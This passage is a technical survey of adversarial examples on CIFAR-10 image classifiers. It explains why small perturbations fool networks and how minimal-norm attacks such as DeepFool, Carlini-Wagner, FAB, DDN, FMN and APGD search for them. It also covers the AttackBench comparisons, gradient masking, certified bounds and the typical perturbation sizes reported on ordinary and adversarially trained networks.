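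Real images are unevenly distributed in pixel space. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that this makes images more concentrated as resolution rises, contrary to what the strongest theorems assume. Ilyas and colleagues add that adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers, so high dimension cannot fully explain why ordinary classifiers fail.

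Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the region of images that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class. They collected a large sample from this region by repeatedly starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. The effective number of directions in which the sample varied was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A region that extends in almost every direction comes close to every image, so the theory predicts that networks whose class regions have fewer dimensions are more robust. Results across 18 networks matched this prediction.

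This is a correlation, and robust training might itself lower the dimension. It is also hard to account for how small the perturbation is. In a simplified model with ellipsoids as class regions, the squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to 50 as the region gains dimensions. Even the smaller figure means a distance of about 7, some forty times the perturbation of 0.18 in the example. The comparison with people is rough too, because people also recognise many images that no camera would produce, such as a cat with grain added.

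Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed a different geometric explanation, in which overfitting tilts the boundary so that it lies close to the photographs in directions where they hardly vary. If so, adversarial perturbations would be accidents of training and contain no information that helps classify new images. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that they do contain such information.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

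Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst perturbation within the size limit to each image, and non-robust otherwise. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favour the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. In this account, an adversarial perturbation replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another.

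Their main experiment on CIFAR-10 had four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, which reached 95.3% accuracy on the test set.
2. For each training image, they picked a new class and searched for a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 that made the network predict it.
3. They gave the perturbed image the new class as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
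4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original, unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

In one version, they picked the new class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so all dog images were assigned the same new class, and a network that relied on visible content would consistently learn the wrong answer. As a control, they repeated both versions with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

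| Network used to make the perturbations | New class at random | Next class in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% |

The new networks had seen only images that looked mislabeled, yet they classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so what they learned must have come from the perturbations. Visible features may account for a little of the 63.3%, since a perturbation can shift them slightly towards the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that measured a small effect of this kind. The 43.7% is stronger evidence, although it is lower, because in that version anything learned from visible content reduces the score. This happened in the control, where the network that scored 5.8% assigned the next class in the list to 65.5% of test images.

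In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. They altered unrelated images until their activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the original training images. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images reached 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% against perturbations of L2 size 0.25. Against the same perturbations, a network trained on the normal data reached 4.5% and an adversarially trained one reached 82.5%, so the altered images provided only part of the benefit of adversarial training.

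The theory predicts that perturbations made for one network should also fool others that have learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabeled images were also fooled most often by perturbations made for another network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the relabeling method to medical data and finds useful nonrobust features there too. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that these features can do harm even without an attacker, since robust networks do better than ordinary ones on some unmodified test photographs.

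Researchers disagree about how general these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares them across training methods. According to the summary in *Natural Jammers*, they are useful when a network learns from labels but not across other methods, which would make them shortcuts for one kind of task.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Some adversarial perturbations do not use shared patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabeling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then used perturbations designed to fool one network without changing the predictions of others with the same architecture. Training on these gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. They call these perturbations "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one network's weights. Random flips,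 crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the original label for 86% of them, but for under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

To find out how common bugs are, researchers attacked one CIFAR-10 network and measured how much the average output of four others changed. They compared this change with the usual difference in average output between clean images of the two classes. Among successful perturbations with an L-infinity budget of one level, 64% moved the other networks' average output by less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 40% at three levels, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight.

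This limits what the relabeling experiment can explain. Its L2 budget of 0.5 was large enough to change shared features, which took an average L2 norm of only 0.38 in Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network. The smallest perturbations are much more likely to be bugs. Training also affects the two weaknesses differently. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes to them, cut the share of bugs at one level from 64% to 28% but left the L2 norm needed to change shared features at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that norm to 1.61.

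### Overlapping features inside the network

Two papers from 2025 investigate whether the cause lies in how networks store what they learn. A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then cannot all be at right angles. If three features share two dimensions and point 120 degrees apart, raising one by 1 lowers each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can combine many such side effects to change a feature that the image barely contains.

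In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. They expect the pattern of overlaps to determine which perturbations work, and present this as a complement to explanations based on the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In small artificial models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. A stronger test of the theory would be to reduce superposition directly in a network of that size and check whether the smallest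 adversarial perturbations get larger.

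## How the smallest perturbation is searched for

For an image x, finding the minimal-norm perturbation means solving this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to

- m(x + δ) < 0, so the label is wrong;
- 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 for every pixel value, so the image is valid.

Neural networks are too complicated to have an exact formula for the smallest perturbation, so attacks search for it step by step, usually with gradients. The predicted label has no useful gradient, because it stays constant up to the decision boundary and then changes abruptly. Attacks instead use the gradient of the margin or another smooth function of the scores. They differ mainly in how they balance causing a misclassification against keeping the norm small.

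### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

The norm is convex, so it would be easy to minimise on its own, because every downhill path leads to the same lowest point. The search is harder because the set of misclassified images is not convex. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, but the image halfway between one misclassified as "deer" and another misclassified as "dog" may be correctly classified as "horse".

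If a network's boundaries were flat, finding the smallest perturbation would only require comparing nine distances, one for each other class. But the boundaries bend, and many points on them may be closer to the original image than the boundary points around them. For example, one stretch of boundary might come within 0.15 of the image and another, in a different direction, within 0.12. Once a search has settled at 0.15, every small move along the boundary makes the perturbation longer, so the search stays there.

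The length of a perturbation found by an attack is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because a shorter perturbation may also flip the label. A single attack doesn't show how large the gap is, but running several gives some idea. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues got an average L2 norm of 0.134 from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.143 from their own. Keeping the shortest perturbation that any of three attacks found for each image lowered the average to 0.128, so the average from the best single attack was nearly 5% higher than that of the shortest perturbations found.

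### DeepFool: repeated flat approximations

DeepFool applies the formula for the distance to a flat boundary over and over:

1. Compute the ten scores and their gradients at the current image.
2. For each of the nine other classes, pretend that the boundary is flat and calculate the distance to it.
3. Move to the nearest of these imaginary boundaries.
4. If the label is still correct, start again from the new image.

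The perturbation is the sum of the steps. The steps tend to end almost exactly on the boundary, so the attack multiplies the sum by 1.02 to cross it.

For example, suppose the margin after moving a distance t in some direction is 2 − 10t + 10t², which reaches zero at t = 0.2764. The initial slope is −10, so the flat approximation puts the boundary at 0.2. The margin there is still 0.4 and the slope is −6, so the second step is 0.067. A third step brings the total to 0.2762, and the extra 2% takes it to 0.282, just past the boundary. In one dimension, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

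The L-infinity version works the same way with the L-infinity distance formula.

DeepFool finds small perturbations much faster than the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues. On a CIFAR-10 network with 11.5% test error, *DeepFool* reports perturbations that averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm and took 1.1 seconds each to compute on a laptop. The earlier method took over 50 seconds to reach 2.4%. A single gradient-sign step, just large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, gave 12%.

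DeepFool can produce a longer perturbation than necessary because each step heads for the boundary nearest to the current image, not the original. It stops at the first crossing and never goes back to shorten the perturbation. The excess length matters more when the boundary is far away or strongly curved. Rony and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations were about 20% longer than those from their own attack on an ordinary network, but more than twice as long on an adversarially trained one.

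### Carlini and Wagner's penalty method

Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the label with a penalty. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ), where f = max(highest other score − score of t, 0)

The penalty f is positive until t has the highest score. It is then zero, and only the norm matters. The constant c sets how much increase in the norm is acceptable for a given gain in score.

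Szegedy and colleagues had earlier used cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimise in training, as the penalty. It depends on the probabilities after softmax, which hardly change while the network gives one class nearly all the probability. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ for this loss near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about half a million times steeper. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on. The scores before softmax change much more steadily during the search. On handwritten digits, using the score difference gave perturbations with an average L2 norm of 1.94 for the easiest target, compared with 2.46 for cross-entropy.

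A flat boundary shows what c does. In the earlier example, with a gap of 5 and a gradient of L2 norm 27.7, the shortest perturbation has length 0.18. At length r, the quantity to minimise is r² + c(5 − 27.7r) until the gap closes. Its slope is 2r − 27.7c, so the search stops at r = 13.9c if it has not yet reached the boundary. With c = 0.01 it stops at 0.139, where the gap is still about 1.2 and the attack has failed. The smallest c that works is

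c = 2 × gap / ‖g‖₂² = 10/767 = 0.013

If the boundary were perfectly flat, any larger c would give the same answer. On a real network, a large c makes the first steps follow whichever direction closes the gap fastest, and the search can end at a point farther away than necessary.

The right c also varies widely from image to image. Rony and colleagues found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on handwritten digits, and often higher ones for adversarially trained networks. This is expected from the formula, because those networks have smaller gradients. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value tried. The smallest c that worked gave a result within 5% of the best over all values of c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

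Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so the attack changes variables instead:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The value of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the image remains valid whatever value of w the search tries. The attack can also start from several random points near the original image to lower the risk of ending in a poor local minimum.

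#### The L-infinity version

Replacing the squared L2 norm with the L-infinity norm does not work, because the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel value has changed by 0.500 and another by 0.499. The gradient of the norm reduces the first change but has no effect on the second, which the penalty f may increase at the same time. After one step the second change is the larger one, and the search goes back and forth without making progress.

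Carlini and Wagner penalise each change by the amount it exceeds a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Each time the attack gets all the changes below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and continues searching from its current solution. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, takes 44 rounds.

The results were good but not always the best. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, repeating small gradient-sign steps gave a lower average L-infinity norm, 0.0078 against 0.0092, but it gave a higher one for random and hardest targets.

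### Following the boundary

Another family of attacks reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it towards the original image. The best known is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary as flat near the current image. It finds the point on that flat boundary nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two. This pulls the search towards the original, which DeepFool does not do. FAB also steps slightly too far to make sure it crosses the boundary, and moves back towards the original whenever the current image is misclassified.

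FAB has no constant c to tune, but it needs gradients for all the classes at every step. This is practical with ten classes but takes much more computation with a thousand. A related attack by Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge and colleagues must start from an image of another class, on the far side of the boundary.

### Adjusting the budget during the search

Making a classifier as wrong as possible within a fixed budget is easier than minimising a norm, because after each step the attack only has to pull the perturbation back within the budget. Rony and colleagues' attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), takes advantage of this by changing the budget as it goes. The budget ε starts at an L2 norm of 1, and each iteration does the following:

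1. Add to δ a step in the direction that increases the cross-entropy loss. The length of this step shrinks from 1 to 0.01 over the run, whatever the size of the gradient.
2. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the current image is already mislabelled, and by 1.05 if not.
3. Rescale δ to have length exactly ε, clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to whole levels.

The factor 0.95 comes from the pixel scale. A hundred consecutive reductions take the budget ε from 1 to 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.0059, or 1.5 pixel levels, which is small enough to find an adversarial example that differs from the original by one level in one value. Near the boundary, reductions and increases alternate, and each pair multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the budget continues to shrink slowly.

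DDN greatly reduced the computation needed for minimal-norm attacks. Rony and colleagues report that, on a CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack used about 36,000 gradient computations per image to reach an average L2 norm of 0.154, while DDN used 100 to reach 0.150. A batch of 1,000 images took DDN 5 seconds, compared with half an hour for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

DDN was designed for L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to L-infinity and other norms with an attack called FMN, which alternates between two update rules.

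The rule for the budget has three cases:

- If the attack has not yet found any adversarial example, ε becomes the norm of the current δ plus the estimated distance to a flat boundary, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient.
- If it has found one but the current image is correctly labelled, ε grows by a small factor, 1 + γ.
- If the current image is mislabelled, ε shrinks by the factor 1 − γ, or to the smallest successful norm so far if that is lower.

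The perturbation update takes a gradient step that lowers the margin, then brings δ back within the budget. The L2 version shortens δ if it is too long, and the L-infinity version cuts any change larger than ε down to ε. Both γ and the gradient step size shrink over time, so the swings across the boundary get smaller.

FMN estimates its own starting ε and lets the perturbation δ be shorter than ε, whereas DDN always rescales δ to length ε. Pintor and colleagues say this rescaling causes problems in norms other than L2 because it hinders exploration.

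In one comparison, five L2 attacks were run on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with about 1,000 queries per run. With the best settings chosen separately for each image, the median norms were similar, ranging from 0.61 for FMN to 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. With the same settings for all images, the medians were 0.66 for DDN, 0.67 for FMN, 0.77 for FAB and 0.86 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Much of the advantage of adaptive budgets thus seems to be that they need less tuning.

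### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimal-norm one

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. It repeatedly takes a gradient step to increase the loss, then brings the perturbation back within the budget. Its results depend on the step size. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD (APGD), checks its progress at intervals. If the search has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

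APGD is the main part of AutoAttack, which many researchers use as a standard test of robustness. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence:

- APGD with cross-entropy;
- APGD with a loss based on ratios of score differences, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant;
- FAB;
- Square, a random search that changes square patches and uses no gradients.

The result is the robust accuracy at one budget, without a perturbation size for each image. To find those sizes with APGD, one has to run it at several budgets. Cinà and colleagues start at an L2 budget of 1, or an L-infinity budget of 1/255, and halve it after each success or double it after each failure. Once they have one budget that works and one that fails, they repeatedly try the midpoint between them.

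Ten runs make the search quite precise. If the smallest budget at which APGD succeeds is 0.18, the attack succeeds at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and fails at 0.125. The six remaining runs narrow the gap between 0.125 and 0.25 to 0.002. But a run that fails by bad luck sends the search to larger budgets, so the result is only an upper bound.

### AttackBench

Published comparisons between attacks are hard to trust because papers use different models, settings and computing budgets. AttackBench ran 102 attack implementations, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code, under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, it tested them against five networks: one ordinary, two adversarially trained, one with a certified defence and one that obstructs gradients.

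Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients. That allows 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark counted the passes without changing the attack's code. It kept the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, since some implementations return only the last one.

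#### How the optimality score works

The score compares an attack with an imaginary best attack, which consists of the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. Plot robust accuracy against the budget ε, and let ε₀ be the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. If ρ is the accuracy on clean images, A the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀ and A* the area under the best attack's curve, then

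optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that always matches the best scores 100%, and one that never succeeds below ε₀ scores zero.

The area under the curve is the average perturbation size, counting misclassified images as zero and anything above ε₀ as ε₀. Suppose the smallest known perturbations for five correctly classified images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Then ε₀ is 0.9 and A* is 0.4. An attack that finds 0.1, 0.25, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 has an area of 0.45, so its score is (0.9 − 0.45)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 90%.

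This does not mean that its perturbations are 10% too large. If the hardest image had needed a perturbation of 1.9 instead of 0.9, and the attack had found it, the same errors on the other images would have given a score of 96%. A single very robust image can therefore raise the scores of all attacks, so small differences between networks or norms are hard to interpret, and it is safer to rank attacks on one network.

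#### Results on CIFAR-10

The figures below are averages over the five networks. "Targeted APGD" aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

| Norm | Attack and library | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | DDN (Foolbox) | 92.9% |
| L2 | APGD (original code) | 92.9% |
| L2 | Targeted APGD (original code) | 92.2% |
| L2 | FMN (Adversarial Library) | 90.8% |
| L2 | DeepFool (Foolbox) | 40.6% |
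| L2 | DeepFool (ART) | 32.3% |
| L-infinity | Targeted APGD (original code) | 97.6% |
| L-infinity | APGD (original code) | 97.5% |
| L-infinity | DeepFool (Foolbox) | 46.8% |

A fixed-budget attack does surprisingly well at finding the smallest perturbation, though it was not built for that task. DeepFool's low scores are partly due to its design, since it stopped after about 80 forward and 80 backward passes on the ordinary network and left most of its allowed passes unused.

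Some of the largest differences were between versions of the same attack. For L2, Foolbox's FMN averaged about 54% over the five networks, while the version in the table averaged 90.8%. In an L1 test, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a setting that made ART start each run from five random points instead of one, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. Anyone who reports a minimal perturbation should therefore name the software as well as the attack.

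Nearly all of the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the length of the step, and none of them uses a fixed step size.

### Combined and gradient-free attacks since 2025

Since no single attack scored 100%, combining them is an obvious next step. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built combinations automatically. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly allocates passes to whichever attack raises average optimality most per pass. They also turned APGD into a minimal-norm attack, APGDmin, which adjusts the perturbation budget within a single run, much as FMN does.

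They tested the combinations on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences that had not been used to build them. For L2, a combination with 12,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 at the usual budget, and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. For L-infinity, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5, and AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more. Existing L2 attacks were therefore still missing some perturbations, while gradient methods seem to have little room to improve on existing L-infinity attacks.

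*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) describes a black-box attack that uses no gradients and updates its solution from ten random samples at a time. The attack targeted the least likely class on 100 CIFAR-10 images and succeeded on all of them, with smaller perturbations than similar sampling methods. Because it was targeted, its perturbation sizes are not comparable with those of untargeted attacks.

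### Gradient masking

Even when small perturbations exist, an attack may also fail to find them because the network's gradients are useless. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a network look more robust than it is.

Defensive distillation, an early defense, trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, such as 100, before softmax, and removes the division after training. The network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. Without the division, softmax then gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. This had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by using the scores directly, and their attacks succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 norm of their perturbations for the easiest target class was 0.36, compared with 0.17 without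 distillation.

Masking can leave an attack able to find adversarial examples but not the closest ones. One of the AttackBench networks uses a defence called k-winners-take-all, in which each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the gradient is a poor guide even a short distance away. On this network, Cinà and colleagues found that one version of FAB fooled the classifier on 98% of images but had an L2 optimality of only 1.2%, because its adversarial examples were much too far from the original images. DeepFool's optimality was 0.9%, while APGD's was 95.8%.

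That network also strongly affects the overall ranking. Across the other four, the same version of FAB averages 94.0% for L2 and DDN averages 95.3%, so the two are nearly equal when gradients are informative.

One way to detect masking is to raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into the same uniform grey, to which the classifier can give only one label. Accuracy on a balanced CIFAR-10 test set should then be at most 10%, and if it stays higher, the attack has missed perturbations that exist.

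Another way to test a defended network is to make adversarial examples on an ordinary network and try them on the defended one. Carlini and Wagner did this with handwritten digits and a network defended by distillation. When they required the wrong class to win by a wide enough margin on the ordinary network, nearly all of the examples fooled the distilled network too. A gradient-free attack such as Square also helps. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that their combinations do not reliably measure defences that obstruct gradients.

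### Certified lower bounds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the predicted label. It gives a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.30 and a certificate rules out everything below 0.12, the true minimum is between 0.12 and 0.30.

For L-infinity, the simplest method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Each pixel value can be anywhere within ε of the original, which gives a range for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on. If the lowest score in the correct class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, no perturbation within ε can change the label.

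The ranges are usually too wide because the method ignores how the values of different units are related. If two units both copy the same pixel value, their difference is always zero, but the method gives it a range from −2ε to 2ε. These errors build up from layer to layer, so researchers usually train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which often lowers accuracy on clean images. The network with a certified defence in AttackBench labels only 39% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

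For L2, the main method for large networks is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If noise with standard deviation σ leaves the label unchanged with probability at least p, the majority label is safe within an L2 distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, the distance is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to the underlying network. Because p comes from a finite sample, it also carries a small, known probability of error.

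Certified accuracy is well below accuracy under attack. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used smoothing to certify about 65% of CIFAR-10 test images at an L2 budget of 0.5. In 2022, Bohang Zhang and colleagues certified about 40% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues attacked, the strongest kept 77% accuracy at the same L2 budget and 68% at the same L-infinity budget. The certified and attacked networks differ, so the gaps do not measure how loose the bounds are for any one network, but they do show how much of the reported robustness is supported only by failed attacks.

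Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score estimates a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. It does not guarantee that bound, because it infers the steepest nearby gradient from a random sample, using the statistics of extreme values. In the earlier example, a margin of 5 and a steepest gradient of 50 guaranteed a distance of 0.1. If the estimate from the sample is 40 instead, the score is 0.125, and a smaller perturbation of 0.11 may still flip the label. Gradient masking makes this worse, because a network that is flat almost everywhere, with a few sudden drops, can get a very high score even when adversarial examples are close by.

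## How small the perturbations are on CIFAR-10 models

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label typically has an L2 norm of about 0.2. In L-infinity, changing each pixel value by at most one or two levels is usually enough. Adversarial training makes both sizes roughly three to four times larger. These figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true minimum, and they depend on how the experimenter averages over images.

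### Measured sizes

Carlini and Wagner attacked their 80% accurate network on the first 1,000 test images. The figures below are for the easiest target class. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) presented FAB and ran it on three networks of the same design. One was an ordinary network, one was trained against L-infinity perturbations, and one was trained against L2 perturbations.

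Pintor and colleagues ran FMN on 1,000 test images and three published networks:

- the Mądry network, which Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity perturbations;
- the Carmon network, which Yair Carmon and colleagues trained against L-infinity perturbations in 2019, with extra unlabelled photographs;
- the Rony network, which Rony and colleagues trained against L2 perturbations.

The "RMS" column converts the L2 norm into the root-mean-square change.

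| Network | Source and statistic | L2 norm | RMS, levels | L-infinity norm | Largest change, levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 80% accurate | Carlini and Wagner, mean | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.0092 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary, 89% accurate | Croce and Hein, mean | 0.21 | 1.0 | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| L-infinity-trained, 79% accurate | Croce and Hein, mean | 0.73 | 3.4 | 0.024 | 6.1 |
| L2-trained, 81% accurate | Croce and Hein, mean | 0.70 | 3.2 | 0.019 | 4.8 |
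| Mądry (L-infinity) | Pintor and colleagues, median | 0.61 | 2.8 | 0.032 | 8.2 |
| Carmon (L-infinity) | Pintor and colleagues, median | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.040 | 10.2 |
| Rony (L2) | Pintor and colleagues, median | 0.91 | 4.2 | 0.024 | 6.1 |

The two norms in each row belong to different perturbations, because they come from separate searches, one for the smallest L2 norm and one for the smallest L-infinity norm.

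Croce and Hein's networks show the effect of adversarial training most clearly, because the design and the attack stay the same. Training against L-infinity perturbations raised the average L2 norm of the smallest perturbations from 0.21 to 0.73 and the average L-infinity norm from 1.5 to 6.1 levels out of 255. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.2% to 79.4%. Even on the adversarially trained network, the smallest L2 perturbation changes a typical value by only about 3 levels.

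A weak attack can greatly overestimate these sizes, and so the network's robustness. On the same three networks, DeepFool gave average L2 norms of 0.28, 0.96 and 0.91, about 30% above FAB's figures. On Carlini and Wagner's network, their version of DeepFool averaged 0.85, five times the 0.17 that their own attack needed.

### Images the network already gets wrong

An image that the network already misclassifies has a minimal size of zero. Including these zeros multiplies the mean by the network's accuracy:

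mean over all images = accuracy × mean over correctly classified images

Counting misclassified images as zeros may explain why Carlini and Wagner's average L2 norm is lower than Croce and Hein's. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used only images that the network classified correctly, but for CIFAR-10 they seem to have used the first 1,000 test images without removing misclassified ones. If 20% of those images counted as zeros, the mean over the rest was 0.17/0.8 = 0.21, the same as Croce and Hein's figure, which excludes misclassified images.

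The L-infinity figures agree less closely. The same correction raises Carlini and Wagner's figure from 2.3 levels to 2.9, nearly twice Croce and Hein's 1.5. The networks differ, and repeated small gradient-sign steps achieved a smaller average perturbation than Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack did on the same network.

Including zeros also makes adversarial training look less effective, because networks trained this way usually misclassify more clean images. With zeros included, Croce and Hein's average L2 norms would be about 0.19 for the ordinary network and 0.58 for the L-infinity-trained one, a 3.1-fold increase instead of a 3.5-fold one.

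The better convention depends on the question. Leaving the zeros out measures how much change it takes to flip a correct label, but it can make a network that gets only the easy images right look more robust than it is. Including them measures how much change it takes to get any wrong answer, but it mixes ordinary errors with adversarial ones.

Pintor and colleagues report the median perturbation size, counting misclassified images as zero and failed attacks as infinity. A single infinite value would make the mean useless but barely changes the median. The zeros lower the median. If a network is 90% accurate, the median over all images is the 44th percentile for correctly classified images, because the zeros make up a fifth of the lower half.

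### The robust accuracy curve

A robust accuracy curve shows the share of images that a network still labels correctly at each attacker budget. It starts at the clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and falls as the budget grows. Its height at any budget is the share of images whose minimal perturbation is larger than that budget.

Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy at five budgets for each network and norm, enough to show how accuracy changes with the budget. The table below gives their L2 results for the ordinary network, using the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached on 500 test images. The clean accuracy is for the network as a whole.

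| L2 budget | Still correct | Newly wrong since the previous budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 10.8% (wrong without any change) |
| 0.1 | 67.6% | 21.6% |
| 0.15 | 53.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.2 | 41.8% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 20.6% | 21.2% |
| 0.4 | 8.0% | 12.6% |

The median and mean perturbation sizes can both be estimated from this curve. It crosses 50% at a budget of about 0.17, which is the median when misclassified images count as zero. The area under the curve is the mean with those zeros included, and it comes to 0.19 if we join the points with straight lines and assume that the curve reaches zero at about 0.6. Dividing by the accuracy of 0.892 excludes the misclassified images and gives 0.21, which matches the mean that Croce and Hein report. All three figures are fair descriptions of the same network, but a reader who saw them in separate papers might think they described different networks.

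The mean perturbation size doesn't show how the sizes are distributed. Suppose every image needs a perturbation of 0.5 to be misclassified by network A, while on network B half the images need 0.1 and half need 0.9. Both means are 0.5. If perturbations are limited to 0.25, network A classifies every image correctly and network B misclassifies half. If the limit is 0.7, network A misclassifies every image and network B still classifies half correctly.

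Robust accuracy at a single budget doesn't show how small a perturbation is enough to cause the failures. An accuracy of 0% at 8 levels could mean that every image fails at 1 level or that every image fails at 7. The choice of budget can also decide which network looks better. With no perturbation, Croce and Hein's ordinary network has an accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 79.4% for their L-infinity-trained one. At 2 levels, the ordinary network drops to 21.2% and the L-infinity-trained one to 65.5%. If both accuracies fall linearly between 0 and 2 levels, they cross at roughly 0.4 levels, which is less than the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

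The shape of the curve can also reveal a failing attack. Cinà and colleagues point out that a median doesn't show whether an attack keeps succeeding at larger budgets. In Croce and Hein's results for the L-infinity-trained network, PGD and FAB agree almost exactly at an L2 budget of 0.5, leaving 48.0% and 48.2% of images correctly classified. Between budgets of 1 and 1.25, PGD's figure barely moves, from 33.8% to 33.2%, while FAB's falls from 21.4% to 11.2%. Most of the images that survive PGD at 1.25 are therefore not robust, and PGD is failing to find perturbations that exist. A test at 0.5 alone would have missed this failure.

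Pintor and colleagues report a median perturbation of 8.2 levels for the Mądry network, so half the images should survive a budget of that size. But in the best evaluation they quote, only 44.0% survive a budget of 8 levels, which would put the median below 8. Their sample of 1,000 images might explain a small part of the gap, and FMN may also have missed some smaller perturbations.

### Differences between images and target classes

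The minimal size varies a lot from image to image. On Croce and Hein's ordinary network, perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.1 cause about a fifth of the test images to be misclassified, while 8% are still classified correctly at 0.4. In L-infinity, changing each pixel value by at most one level causes about a third of the images to be misclassified, and 5% are still classified correctly at three levels.

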